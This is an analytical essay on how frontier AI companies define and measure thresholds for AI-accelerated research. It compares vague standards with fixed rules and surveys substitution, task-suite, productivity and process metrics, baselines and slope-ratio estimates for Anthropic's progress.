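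In Kaplow's analysis, rules usually take more work to write than standards, because lawmakers have to gather the information in advance. Standards take more work to use, because people have to guess what a court will think and the court then has to work it out. Rules also tend to guide behavior better when people can easily find out what they require. Rules are therefore usually worth the extra work when the same situation comes up often, since lawmakers do that work once and everybody saves effort each time the rule applies.

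On that reasoning, an acceleration threshold should probably be a standard, because a company might cross it only once, and the information needed to draw a good line is scarce now but should be easier to get as the company approaches it. This is a serious argument for leaving some of the wording loose.

But the comparison assumes that a court decides what the vague term means. Under Anthropic's policy, the company itself decides what "substantially" means, after seeing the evidence, as if drivers decided at the end of each trip what speed had been reasonable. Drivers who police their own compliance with a 55-mph limit can cheat too, but they have to misreport their speed, and a passenger who saw the speedometer can contradict them.

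Vague thresholds make it harder for an AI company's employees to report a violation. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and lets staff report suspected violations anonymously. If the threshold were a number, an employee could report that the company had passed it and kept quiet, but under a vaguer standard they could often report only that they would have judged the evidence differently. Outsiders are in a still weaker position because they don't know what stronger safeguards would cost the company, so they can't easily tell whether its doubts about the evidence are sincere.

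Courts also make standards more definite over time, because earlier decisions guide later ones. Anthropic's published determinations could do something similar, but Anthropic changed the threshold's wording three times in 2026, so a determination under one version may give little guidance under the next.

A rule is also weaker if the company bound by it can rewrite it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the trust, and the company may publish the new version on the day it takes effect. Still, rewriting a rule leaves a record that people can criticize, whereas a company can start reading "substantially" more strictly without changing any text. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that when a company states explicitly how much risk it will accept, outsiders have a reference point for noticing when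 its standards weaken.

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) distinguishes how detailed a law is from when someone supplies the detail, which the word "vague" tends to blur. The distinction helps explain why people disagree about whether Anthropic's threshold has become more precise. In 2024 the threshold was a single figure, fixed in advance. By July 2026 it was much more detailed, with two baselines and extra conditions about causes and the future, but the company supplies most of the content when it makes a determination. Defenders therefore have a point when they call it more precise, as do critics who call it vaguer.

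### How far the replies succeed

Defenders reply that vague wording can make it easier to declare that a threshold has been crossed. This reply is strong for "plausible", because a company can't delay a declaration for years by saying the evidence about causes is incomplete. It is weaker for "expect", which lets a company act on a forecast but does little to make a reluctant company forecast a doubling. It fails for "substantially" and "seems likely", which add conditions and so give a company more reasons to hold back. Overall, the wording usefully lets a company act early if it wants to, but it doesn't meet the critics' demand for a threshold that would oblige a reluctant company to act.

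The other common reply is that a precise line in the wrong place invites gaming. Suppose the threshold were a gain of 20 points in a calendar year on a named index. A company that had gained 19 by December could hold back a finished model until January. It could also lobby to change which benchmarks go into the index. The threshold might also respond to the wrong thing, such as a large purchase of chips, or turn out to be in the wrong place, as Anthropic's 2023 autonomy threshold did.

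This is a good objection to a crude line, but a weaker one to fixing a line in advance. As Kaplow emphasizes, how simple a law is and when its content is decided are separate questions. A rule could specify how to adjust for chip purchases, though writing it would take work. Loose wording also doesn't prevent gaming. Under the current text, a company that wants to avoid crossing a threshold doesn't need to delay a model. It can adopt a stricter reading of one word, which outsiders would find harder to detect. The risk of a badly placed line is a reason to let someone override the number, but that doesn't have to be the company.

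It is harder to say who other than the developer could judge whether a threshold has been crossed. Mowshowitz accepts that a government with an arbitrary veto over model releases might use it as leverage for other purposes. He still wants more concrete wording until there is a process people can trust, partly because a policy that relies on good faith at Anthropic would also have to rely on it at OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Anthropic says there are no well-established organizations or procedures for outside review. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create them by committing to work with them. The shortage of reviewers is a reasonable excuse for a year or two, but METR's reviews in 2026 suggest that the excuse was already getting weaker.

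Perhaps these documents were never going to bind anyone tightly. Stelling and colleagues suggest that current frameworks may be better understood as tools for companies to improve their own risk management than as tools for outsiders to hold them to account. On that view, a vague threshold can still be useful by getting staff to look for acceleration and argue about it, but other companies and governments shouldn't plan around it as though it were a promise.

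Anterola and colleagues criticize the wording but want to keep a threshold on the rate of AI progress. They want it to have a minimum level and a measurement procedure that all companies share, so that an auditor could compare the companies.

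## Proposals to replace them with task-based or productivity-based criteria

If all companies used the same measurement procedure, the rate of AI progress would be easier to audit, but somebody would still have to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help. The alternatives are meant to avoid that estimate. Some are based on whether AI could take over a researcher's job, or on which tasks it can complete. Others are based on how much more researchers get done with AI, or on how a company runs its research.

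Few of these proposals were written as complete replacements for the thresholds. Most come from forecasters who wanted a well-defined milestone or researchers who wanted to track a trend. They specify what to measure but usually not what result should require a company to act, so anyone who adopted one would have to add a trigger.

### Replacing the researchers

A company meets a substitution criterion when AI could do a specified job, such as the work of an entry-level researcher or, in Anthropic's current policy, the work of the whole research staff. Anthropic and Google both have thresholds of this kind, and each judges for itself whether its models meet them.

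Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, counts AI research as fully automated if firing all the technical staff at the leading AI company would slow its technical progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. A company that gains 20 points a year on some index would have to keep gaining more than 15 without its technical staff. Cotra calls the 25% "pretty arbitrary", and she wrote the definition for forecasting, so it doesn't oblige a company to do anything.

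How much a company would lose without its people is a separate question from how much it would lose without its AI. Cotra's example is farming. If nobody could do any farm work, output would fall by 100%, because tractors don't run farms by themselves. If farmers lost their machines, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines need each other. She uses them to define three milestones:

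- adequacy, when AI can make at least some progress with no people at all;
- parity, when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people;
- supremacy, when removing the people would speed progress up, because working with them costs more than they add.

Cotra applies each of these to AI research and to AI production (the chips, factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems), which gives six milestones. Her 25% test for AI research falls somewhat beyond parity. In an invented example, a company gains 20 points a year, but would gain 12 without its people or 6 without its AI. It has passed parity, since losing the AI would reduce its yearly gain by 14 points and losing the people by only 8. But it fails the 25% test, because 8 points is 40% of that gain.

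In April 2026, Cotra thought that adequacy in AI research was very close and might already have arrived, and that parity could take another couple of years after that. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project use a similar milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. In November the forecasters all predicted that this would likely happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed things down much.

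No company will fire its researchers to run Cotra's test, so applying it requires a guess about how research would go without them, just as a pace threshold requires a guess about how it would go without AI. Adequacy is especially hard to detect because, as Cotra points out, no one would hand research over to AI that could barely do it. Waiting for a later milestone makes the test easier to apply but could miss the acceleration from partial automation, a possibility that METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February Risk Report for overlooking.

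A company can at least try substitution on a small scale. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes such an experiment, on the problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves.

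But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The trial also doesn't show what would happen over a longer period. In April, Cotra expected that agents left to run all AI research would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. A fair test would probably require giving AI a whole team's work for several months, including the choice of projects. This would be expensive, but a company could do it with one team.

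### Testing models on fixed tasks

Another approach is to set the threshold at a score on a set of research tasks. Anthropic, for example, gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and tells it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold, according to Anthropic. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. A policy could require stronger safeguards once a model beats the human result on half of the tasks in such a set. The company could run the tests itself or give an outside evaluator access to the model.

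Scores on different sets of tasks are hard to compare, so METR instead uses task length, which it measures by timing skilled people. It has models attempt the same tasks and usually reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. One task in METR's set is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips, which takes programmers about eight hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. By this measure, GPT-2 (2019) could handle tasks of about two seconds and GPT-5 (2025) tasks of around three hours.

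A threshold on task length could require stronger safeguards once a model completes half of the research tasks that take an expert 160 hours, or about a month of work. The delay caused by setting such a threshold too high is fairly easy to estimate. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time for task length at about four months. If the safeguards were needed at 40-hour tasks, a 160-hour threshold would be two doublings too high and would trigger them about eight months late.

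The required success rate also matters. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that early in 2026, the most advanced model succeeded on 80% of tasks that take an expert an hour and ten minutes. Anthropic gives a task length of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from about the same time. A company that could choose between success rates after seeing the results would have a lot of control over whether its model met the criterion.

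These tests may miss the part of research that is hardest for AI. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, as in much of coding, but this is harder for work such as choosing a research direction. METR added more open-ended tasks to its set in November 2026. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model could therefore pass a threshold made up mostly of coding tasks while people still did the work that determined how fast research moved.

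Anthropic has tried to test judgment more directly. It took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. The best model of November 2025 scored 51%. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice could be improved on, so the 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgment than the company's researchers, and the increase from 51% is more informative than the 64% itself.

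Defenders of task suites can reply that evaluators can keep adding harder and more realistic tasks. METR is doing this, but it gets expensive. If five experts each completed 100 month-long tasks, the human comparison alone would take about 42 years of expert work. For some of its newer tasks, METR relies on estimates of how long people would take. Scoring also depends more on judgment as tasks get closer to real research. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

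Chan and colleagues note that scores depend on how the evaluator sets up the test, including the software that lets the model act as an agent. A company that wants to stay below the threshold could therefore get a low score by putting little effort into the setup, which is easier than hiding results and doesn't require lying. An outside evaluator could catch this, but it would need access to unreleased models and enough staff to test them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's results page, covers public models and warns that METR may skip some releases because of limited capacity.

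### Measuring how much more researchers get done

A productivity threshold could be as simple as "AI triples what the median researcher gets done". OpenAI's High threshold is also of this kind. An AI company would usually measure productivity itself, since it employs the researchers, but it could let an outsider run the study.

The most rigorous method is a controlled trial, in which researchers do some randomly chosen tasks with AI and others without it. Such trials worked better when people used AI on one task at a time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which complicates measures based on completion time. Suppose a task takes a developer an hour and a half by hand. With AI, she runs four such tasks at once and finishes them all in two hours. She has done six hours' work in two, an uplift of 3, but a simple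 comparison of completion times would suggest that AI slowed her down, because each task took two hours instead of one and a half.

Surveys are easier to run. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR had found little value in a different staff survey that Anthropic used in its February Risk Report, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

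A company can also count output. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code to the company's codebase per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Within a few months, the same company had figures of 4 and 8, so whether it had crossed a threshold of 5 would have depended on which measure the policy named.

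AI also changes which work people do. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Counting all four years as time saved would produce an enormous uplift, but presumably nobody would have spent four years on those fixes. Anthropic's poll avoids this problem by covering only projects people would have done anyway, but that leaves out useful new work. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog argued that "current work acceleration" and "fraction of work done by AIs" are nearly useless as measures because they ignore such changes. He preferred to ask how much faster researchers would have to work to gain as much as they gain from AI, though he thought even that was not ideal.

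Even a perfect measure of uplift would not show how much faster AI was improving. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making researchers about five times as fast would double the pace of progress, while Anthropic's estimate implies that doubling it would take a far larger speedup. A policy that used uplift as a proxy for the pace of progress would have to settle that disagreement.

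Productivity uplift can rise before the overall pace of AI research does, which makes it useful as a warning. It can also be measured team by team, and Chan and colleagues suggest comparing safety teams with capabilities teams. If AI made the capabilities teams four times as productive and the safety teams only one and a half times, a company would have good reason to act, whatever was happening to the overall pace.

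### Measuring how the research is done

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, many of them about a company's ordinary operations. One is algorithmic efficiency, or how much less computing power it takes each year to reach the same score on a test. Another is the share of research spending that goes to computing power, which should rise as AI takes over work from paid staff. They also want companies to record how researchers spend their time, how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and what AI is allowed to do without human approval.

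Chan and colleagues propose that companies collect most of the data, while outside researchers estimate headcount and the use of computing power from public sources. Governments would set up confidential reporting for sensitive figures, such as AI's part in major decisions, and might publish only industry totals. Chan and colleagues stress that no single metric is reliable. They would worry more if, for example, AI's role in high-stakes decisions grew while defects in its work increased.

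In September 2026, Anthropic published some measurements of this kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and proposed that other companies do the same. The measurements cover how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. In August, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, meaning that it completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised, corrected its course and approved the results. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

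Those figures show that whether a threshold has been crossed depends heavily on the level of automation it names. If the threshold were half of all work, Anthropic would have been far past it for collaboration, about halfway to it for leading, and far below it for full autonomy. The share of code that AI writes would be a poor substitute, because it had passed 80% at Anthropic by May, when people still chose most of the goals.

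Computing power may be the easiest of these to check. Anthropic called it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). But an auditor has to know what a company used its chips for, as well as how many it used. In one week of July, Anthropic devoted 6% of its AI research computing to safety research. Checking that figure would require published definitions of the categories and someone to rerun the classification on a random sample, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the proposal. To verify the automation figures, outsiders would have to check the AI model that grades the work. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them about as much access as its own risk assessors have.

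All of these measures can change for reasons unrelated to automation. Spending on computing power rises when chips get more expensive, and efficiency can jump when people have a good idea. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of capabilities began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. A month earlier, one of the leading models could complete only software tasks that take a person about four minutes, so automated research can hardly have been the main cause.

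The larger problem is that nobody has said what companies should do when the measurements reach a given level. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have both published measurements, but neither has proposed levels at which it would limit AI's work. A company could report for years that AI leads 26%, then 50%, then 80% of its research without ever having to act.

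Their own proposal does have a trigger, which is failing an audit. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI's help. Those people would need to understand the design, the code and the process thoroughly, and know the results well. They wouldn't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry fully can. If they failed, they would have to pause that work and any release that depended on it until they had fixed the problem. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases.

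Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits, which would have a 90% chance of catching at least one failure if a tenth of all projects would fail. They estimate that the pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting setup. That is little time for a leading AI company. But the audits test whether people understand the research, which may not depend on how fast it is going. A careful company could pass every audit even after doubling its pace, and carelessness could lead to failures at a company that hasn't sped up.

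Defenders of plain reporting can reply that it is too early to choose trigger levels, and that a few years of comparable figures would make the choice better informed. Waiting is reasonable if there is time, but if progress is already accelerating, companies may need to pick provisional levels now and correct them later.

### How the four families compare

Concrete thresholds have a drawback. In a survey of 25 people that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one AI researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes from the abstract intelligence explosion risk". The table partly supports this. Its ratings are rough, and the last row gives the pace threshold for comparison.

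| Family | Can it be measured? | Does it track the danger? | How late does it signal? | How easily is it gamed? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | By estimate, or in small trials | Closely, if the fear is research that runs without people | Late, unless the job is a junior one | Fairly easily: keep people in a few key roles and call them essential | Only with access to staff and projects |
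| Task suites | Yes, until models outgrow the tasks | Loosely, since most tasks test execution more than judgment | Early | Fairly easily: test with a weak setup | Yes for public models; others need access |
| Productivity | Roughly, and the methods disagree | Partly, since chips and waiting time also matter | Early | Easily in surveys, less so in trials | Trials yes, surveys barely |
| Process measures | Mostly, from company records | Partly, and it varies by metric | Early for AI's share of the work, late for efficiency | Fairly easily: reclassify work or computing | Computing fairly well; the rest needs auditors |
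| Pace of progress | Roughly, against an estimated baseline | Closely | Late, unless the company acts on a forecast | Fairly easily: choose a convenient baseline | Partly, from public benchmarks |

Task suites are the easiest to measure and to check from outside, but they are the weakest guide to the danger. Substitution is a much better guide but is harder to measure and check. A controlled trial of productivity is a decent compromise, but people with the right skills are expensive, and researchers willing to work without AI tools become harder to find as the tools improve.

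### One developer under four thresholds

Suppose a developer used to gain 10 points a year on a broad index of capabilities before AI contributed much to its research, and gained 15 this year. The table applies one threshold from each family to it. (All the thresholds and figures are invented.)

| Family | Threshold | The developer's result | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Progress would slow by less than 25% without the technical staff | Managers estimate 60% | No |
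| Task suite | A model completes half of a secret set of research tasks that take an expert a month | 58% | Yes |
| Productivity | AI triples the median researcher's output in a controlled trial | 2.4 times | No |
| Process | AI leads at least half of the research work | 55% | Yes |

These results are consistent with each other. The developer's models can carry out a month-long project once somebody has defined it, and they lead most of the company's day-to-day work. People still choose the projects and check the results, which takes much of their time and keeps the uplift below 3. Without people, the agents would pursue many bad ideas, so progress would fall from 15 points a year to 6.

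Some of the verdicts could easily change. If the policy allowed a survey instead of a trial, and the median researcher reported an uplift of 4, the developer would cross the productivity threshold. The developer could also get back under the process threshold by telling researchers to divide projects into smaller pieces and hand them to the AI one at a time. The AI would do nearly the same work, but more of it would count as collaborating and less as leading, which could bring the AI-led share down from 55% to 45%, below the threshold.

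Suppose the developer buys many more chips and its progress rises to 20 points a year, double its old pace. Its models are no better at research than before, and the four verdicts could all stay the same. That is an advantage if the worry is AI taking over AI research, but a weakness if the worry is that safety teams have too little time between models, because faster progress leaves them less time whatever its cause.

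The developer could also adopt all four thresholds, but it would have to decide how to combine them. If crossing any one were enough, it would already need the stronger safeguards, whereas requiring all four could let it wait until its own researchers were nearly redundant. It might do better to attach lighter duties, such as outside measurement and more frequent reports, to the task and process thresholds, and save the most demanding safeguards for the other two. This would work only if the task and process thresholds were crossed first. A developer whose models did badly on the secret tasks but were very good at its own kind of research could reach the other two with little warning.

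## What the doubling is measured against

A company can apply the thresholds in that table without knowing how fast its progress used to be, but it needs that number to apply a pace threshold. Part of the calculation is arithmetic, which has a right answer but is easy to get wrong. The rest depends on which earlier pace the company uses and how it estimates that pace from the data. Anthropic's policy settles only some of those choices.

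### Why doubling the pace squares the yearly growth

In Anthropic's example, effective compute grows ninefold in a baseline year. Doubling the pace fits two years of growth into one, so effective compute grows 81-fold. In general, if effective compute grows by a factor of G in a baseline year, it grows by a factor of G^s in a year at s times the pace.

The speed-up between two yearly growth factors is the logarithm of the new factor divided by the logarithm of the old one. For 18 and 9, it is about 1.3. A company that mistook 18-fold growth for a doubling would therefore declare the threshold met when progress was only about 30% faster. Doubling times give the same result. Effective compute doubles about every 3.8 months at ninefold growth, every 2.9 months at 18-fold, and every 1.9 months at 81-fold.

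METR's measurements of task length show something close to a real doubling of pace. METR's older estimate was that this length doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. The post *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year by early 2026 and called the newer pace probably temporary. The yearly factor had tripled, but growth was only about 1.9 times as fast, because two years at the older pace would multiply task length by nearly 11.

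If compute keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the total growth rate requires algorithms to improve three times as fast in Anthropic's example, where they supply half of the total. If they supplied two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. The multiple is 1 plus 1 divided by their share. Cotra gives the same range, 2.5 to 3, under assumptions she considers reasonable.

An index measured in points is simpler. If ninefold growth in effective compute always adds 10 points, then 81-fold growth adds 20, and doubling the pace means doubling the yearly gain. This works only if a point represents the same growth factor in effective compute everywhere on the scale, which is hard to establish.

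### Twice which earlier pace?

Suppose an index of this kind rose 10 points a year for four years. Then people found a better way to train models, with no help from AI, and it rose 16 points a year for the next two. This year it rose 22. (The numbers are invented.)

The pace is 2.2 times that of the first period, about 1.4 times that of the second, and 1.8 times the average of 12 across all six earlier years. Only the first of these ratios amounts to a doubling, although all three are calculated correctly.

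Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the baseline is the faster period's 16 points a year, provided that pace lasted for at least three model generations. The index would then have to rise 32 points in a year to meet the threshold. Under the February version, which compared progress with 2018 to 2024, the baseline might well have been 10 and the threshold 20, in which case this year's rise of 22 points would have been enough.

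There is good reason to prefer the faster period, because if people once managed 16 points a year by themselves, a return to 16 after a slow patch isn't evidence that AI has sped up research. Requiring three generations also stops one lucky release from setting the baseline. The drawback is that each sustained speed-up from a cause other than AI permanently raises the threshold. At 32 points a year, progress would be more than three times as fast as in the first period, so safety teams would have less than a third of the time they once had for each step.

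The company also has to decide when AI's contribution became significant, because the baseline period ends then. The change was gradual, so the date is a matter of judgment. If staff conclude that coding assistants already mattered during the 16-point years, they have to exclude some of those years from the baseline. That may leave fewer than three generations at 16, in which case the baseline falls. An earlier date therefore makes the threshold easier to meet, which gives a company that wants to avoid meeting it a reason to choose a later one.

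### When AI offsets a slowdown

Progress must be at least double the old pace and also at least double the pace that Anthropic would expect now without significant AI contributions. How much AI has to contribute therefore depends on what else has changed. If other causes have sped progress up, AI has to double that faster pace. If they have slowed it to a fraction f of the old pace, AI has to multiply the slower pace by 2/f. For example, if a chip shortage halves what people can achieve alone, AI has to make progress four times as fast as it would otherwise be, because doubling it would only restore the old pace.

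If AI has less than doubled the pace of progress, the threshold is not met, even if the overall pace has doubled. Suppose progress is twice as fast as in the baseline period, but a fifth of the increase came from other causes. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2 times the baseline, so the company would need to reach 2.4 times the baseline to meet the threshold. Anthropic's actual situation is similar, because METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the company's current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. On those central figures, Anthropic's observed progress had not quite reached the threshold, even though the headline was that its pace had doubled.

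Cotra, who concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold, summarized the condition as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Her summary leaves out the comparison with what today's rate would be without AI, which is harder to meet whenever other causes have sped up progress.

### How benchmark scores become a rate

The measurements behind these estimates come mostly from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI created. Both indices combine many benchmark scores into one number for each model. A simple average wouldn't work over several years, because the tests that distinguished models in 2024 are too easy for the models of 2026, and few people ran the old models on the new tests.

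ECI deals with this through item response theory, a statistical method long used in school testing. It estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together, choosing the values that best fit all the available scores. In a simple version, a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's ability. On the same benchmark, a model one unit more able scores 73%, and a model two units more able scores 88%.

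Suppose model A scores 50% on an old test and model B scores 73%, so B is one unit ahead. On a newer, harder test, B scores 50% and model C scores 73%, so C is one unit ahead of B. That puts C two units ahead of A, even though A and C never took the same test. Such comparisons are only as reliable as the results from models that, like B, took both tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, explains that Anthropic's version (AECI) covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, with relatively little overlap with Epoch's public data. AECI scores therefore aren't directly comparable with public ECI scores.

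The method also becomes less precise as models approach perfect scores. In this simple version, a difference of one percentage point corresponds to about 0.04 units of ability near 50%, but about 0.21 near 95%. A few mislabeled answers can therefore noticeably change a high-scoring model's estimated ability. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated.

To turn the scores into a rate, an analyst plots them by model date and fits two straight lines, one before a chosen break and one after it. Each line's slope is measured in points per year, and the slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means the index is rising twice as fast as it did before the break.

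One objection is that index points may not be equal steps. *General capability*, a critique of attempts to put AI capability on a scale, compares ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Modeling assumptions determine the spacing on both scales. Converting every score linearly, as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change the slope ratio, but stretching only the top of the scale does. If each recent point represented a quarter less capability than an older one, a ratio of 2 in index points would be a ratio of 1.5 in capability.

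The critique adds that benchmark developers respond to the models they see, so ECI and task length could both show an acceleration that comes from how people design tests. I don't think anyone has a full answer to this.

 A fault in the tests should affect every company's models, though, so it can't easily explain a speed-up at one company alone.

### METR's estimate

METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The central estimate is just short of a doubling, but the interval ranges from a moderate speed-up to nearly a tripling.

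This kind of confidence interval covers only noise in the data under one method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that when METR varied the analysis, its estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean the pace has barely changed, to 2.9, which would mean it has nearly tripled.

METR's broader conclusion, that progress is around twice as fast, also rests on other evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how it relates to wider real-world capability. Anthropic's threshold concerns aggregate capabilities, so someone has to judge whether progress on benchmarks fairly reflects progress in the capabilities they don't measure.

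The comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025, which *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) shortened to "a year earlier". The difference doesn't matter if progress was steady over those nineteen months, as a single straight line assumes. If progress was already speeding up, it was faster in the last few months than the period's average, so the ratio would be lower if measured against those months.

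The ratio depends heavily on whose models are counted. It fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of its recent progress is catching up and 1.9 is probably too high. Another explanation it offered is that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Their scores would then be a misleading comparison, and 1.4 would probably be too low.

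In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that dates from 2024, nostalgebraist responded to METR's report with a detailed version of the catching-up explanation, looking at each company separately. The industry's speed-up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, came mainly from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Each company had sped up only once, and perhaps Anthropic was getting the same benefit from training models to reason, a year late.

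If so, the baseline depends on whose progress the policy is about, and Anthropic's wording allows either of two readings. For Anthropic alone, the fastest earlier rate is its own before October 2025, and the recent pace is close to double that. For the whole industry, the fastest earlier rate is the one OpenAI set after 2024, when AI agents were still too weak to explain it, and the recent pace is well short of double that. The invented index with 10, 16 and 22 points has the same ambiguity.

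### One leap or a steeper trend?

Anthropic had already faced another version of the problem in April, when its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported gains above the previous trend. The company attributed the gains to causes other than AI-accelerated research and concluded that the model didn't cross the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

Anthropic calculated the slope ratio from the same scores with the break in different places. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. The later slope represents a rise of roughly 11 points in both cases, over four and a half months in the first and two months in the second.

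The slope also depends on which date is used for each model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, but its staff had been using an early version since February 24, less than three weeks after the release of Opus 4.6. Dating Mythos Preview by internal use and Opus 4.6 by release would make the slope far too steep. Dating both the same way avoids most of the distortion, but some remains if the company holds some models back for longer than others.

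Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was only 1.0 points above the old trend line. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend. The slope ratio uses only models that beat the previous best, so it includes Mythos Preview but leaves out Opus 4.7.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd listed several possible explanations for Mythos Preview. It could have been a fluke, Anthropic could have been catching up after lagging on ECI, or the company could have done an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times the size. A run like that brings future progress forward, but the company can't keep increasing the size at that rate. Todd would expect the faster pace to last only if AI was speeding up research, or if models were picking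 up general skills that make further gains easier.

A one-time jump becomes easier to tell from a lasting doubling as time passes. Suppose an index rises 1 point a month, jumps 6 points at once, and then goes back to rising 1 point a month. Two months after the jump, it has gained 8 points instead of 2, so progress looks four times as fast. After six months the ratio is 2, after a year it is 1.5, and after two years it is 1.25. A lasting doubling would still give a ratio of 2. The 4.28 from April was weak evidence of a new trend because it covered only two months.

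Much more evidence was available by October. If Mythos Preview had only added a leap of 5.8 points to a trend of about 15 points a year, Anthropic would have gained about 21 points in the year, or 1.4 times the old pace. METR's ratio of 1.9 implies a gain of about 29 points. The leap would therefore account for a bit less than half of the progress beyond the old trend, though the comparison is rough because these figures come from different versions of the analysis.

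dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, tried to separate the two by redrawing METR's graph. Allowing for a leap at Mythos, the slope after it was 1.63 times the slope before. Allowing ten weeks for Anthropic to benefit from using the model raised this to 1.69. dprkay accepts that METR's data rule out a leap with no change in slope, and suspects that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. The error bars are wide enough that this could also be noise.

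The unreleased models in METR's data make it hard to argue that Mythos was a single step and that the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed. Mowshowitz writes that one could argue this from the released models alone. Including the unreleased models also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to 1.9. An outsider who had only the released models would have had weaker evidence.

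A leap and a steeper trend can also occur together. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the arrival of reasoning models brought a one-off leap in performance and then a trend two to three times as fast. But several other curves, including ones that bend smoothly upward, fitted each measure about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate. A curve that bends smoothly upward has no single "old pace" to double. If an index gains 8, 11, 15 and then 21 points in successive years, its pace in the fourth year is 1.4 times that of the third year but 2.6 times that of the first.

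### What the policy leaves open

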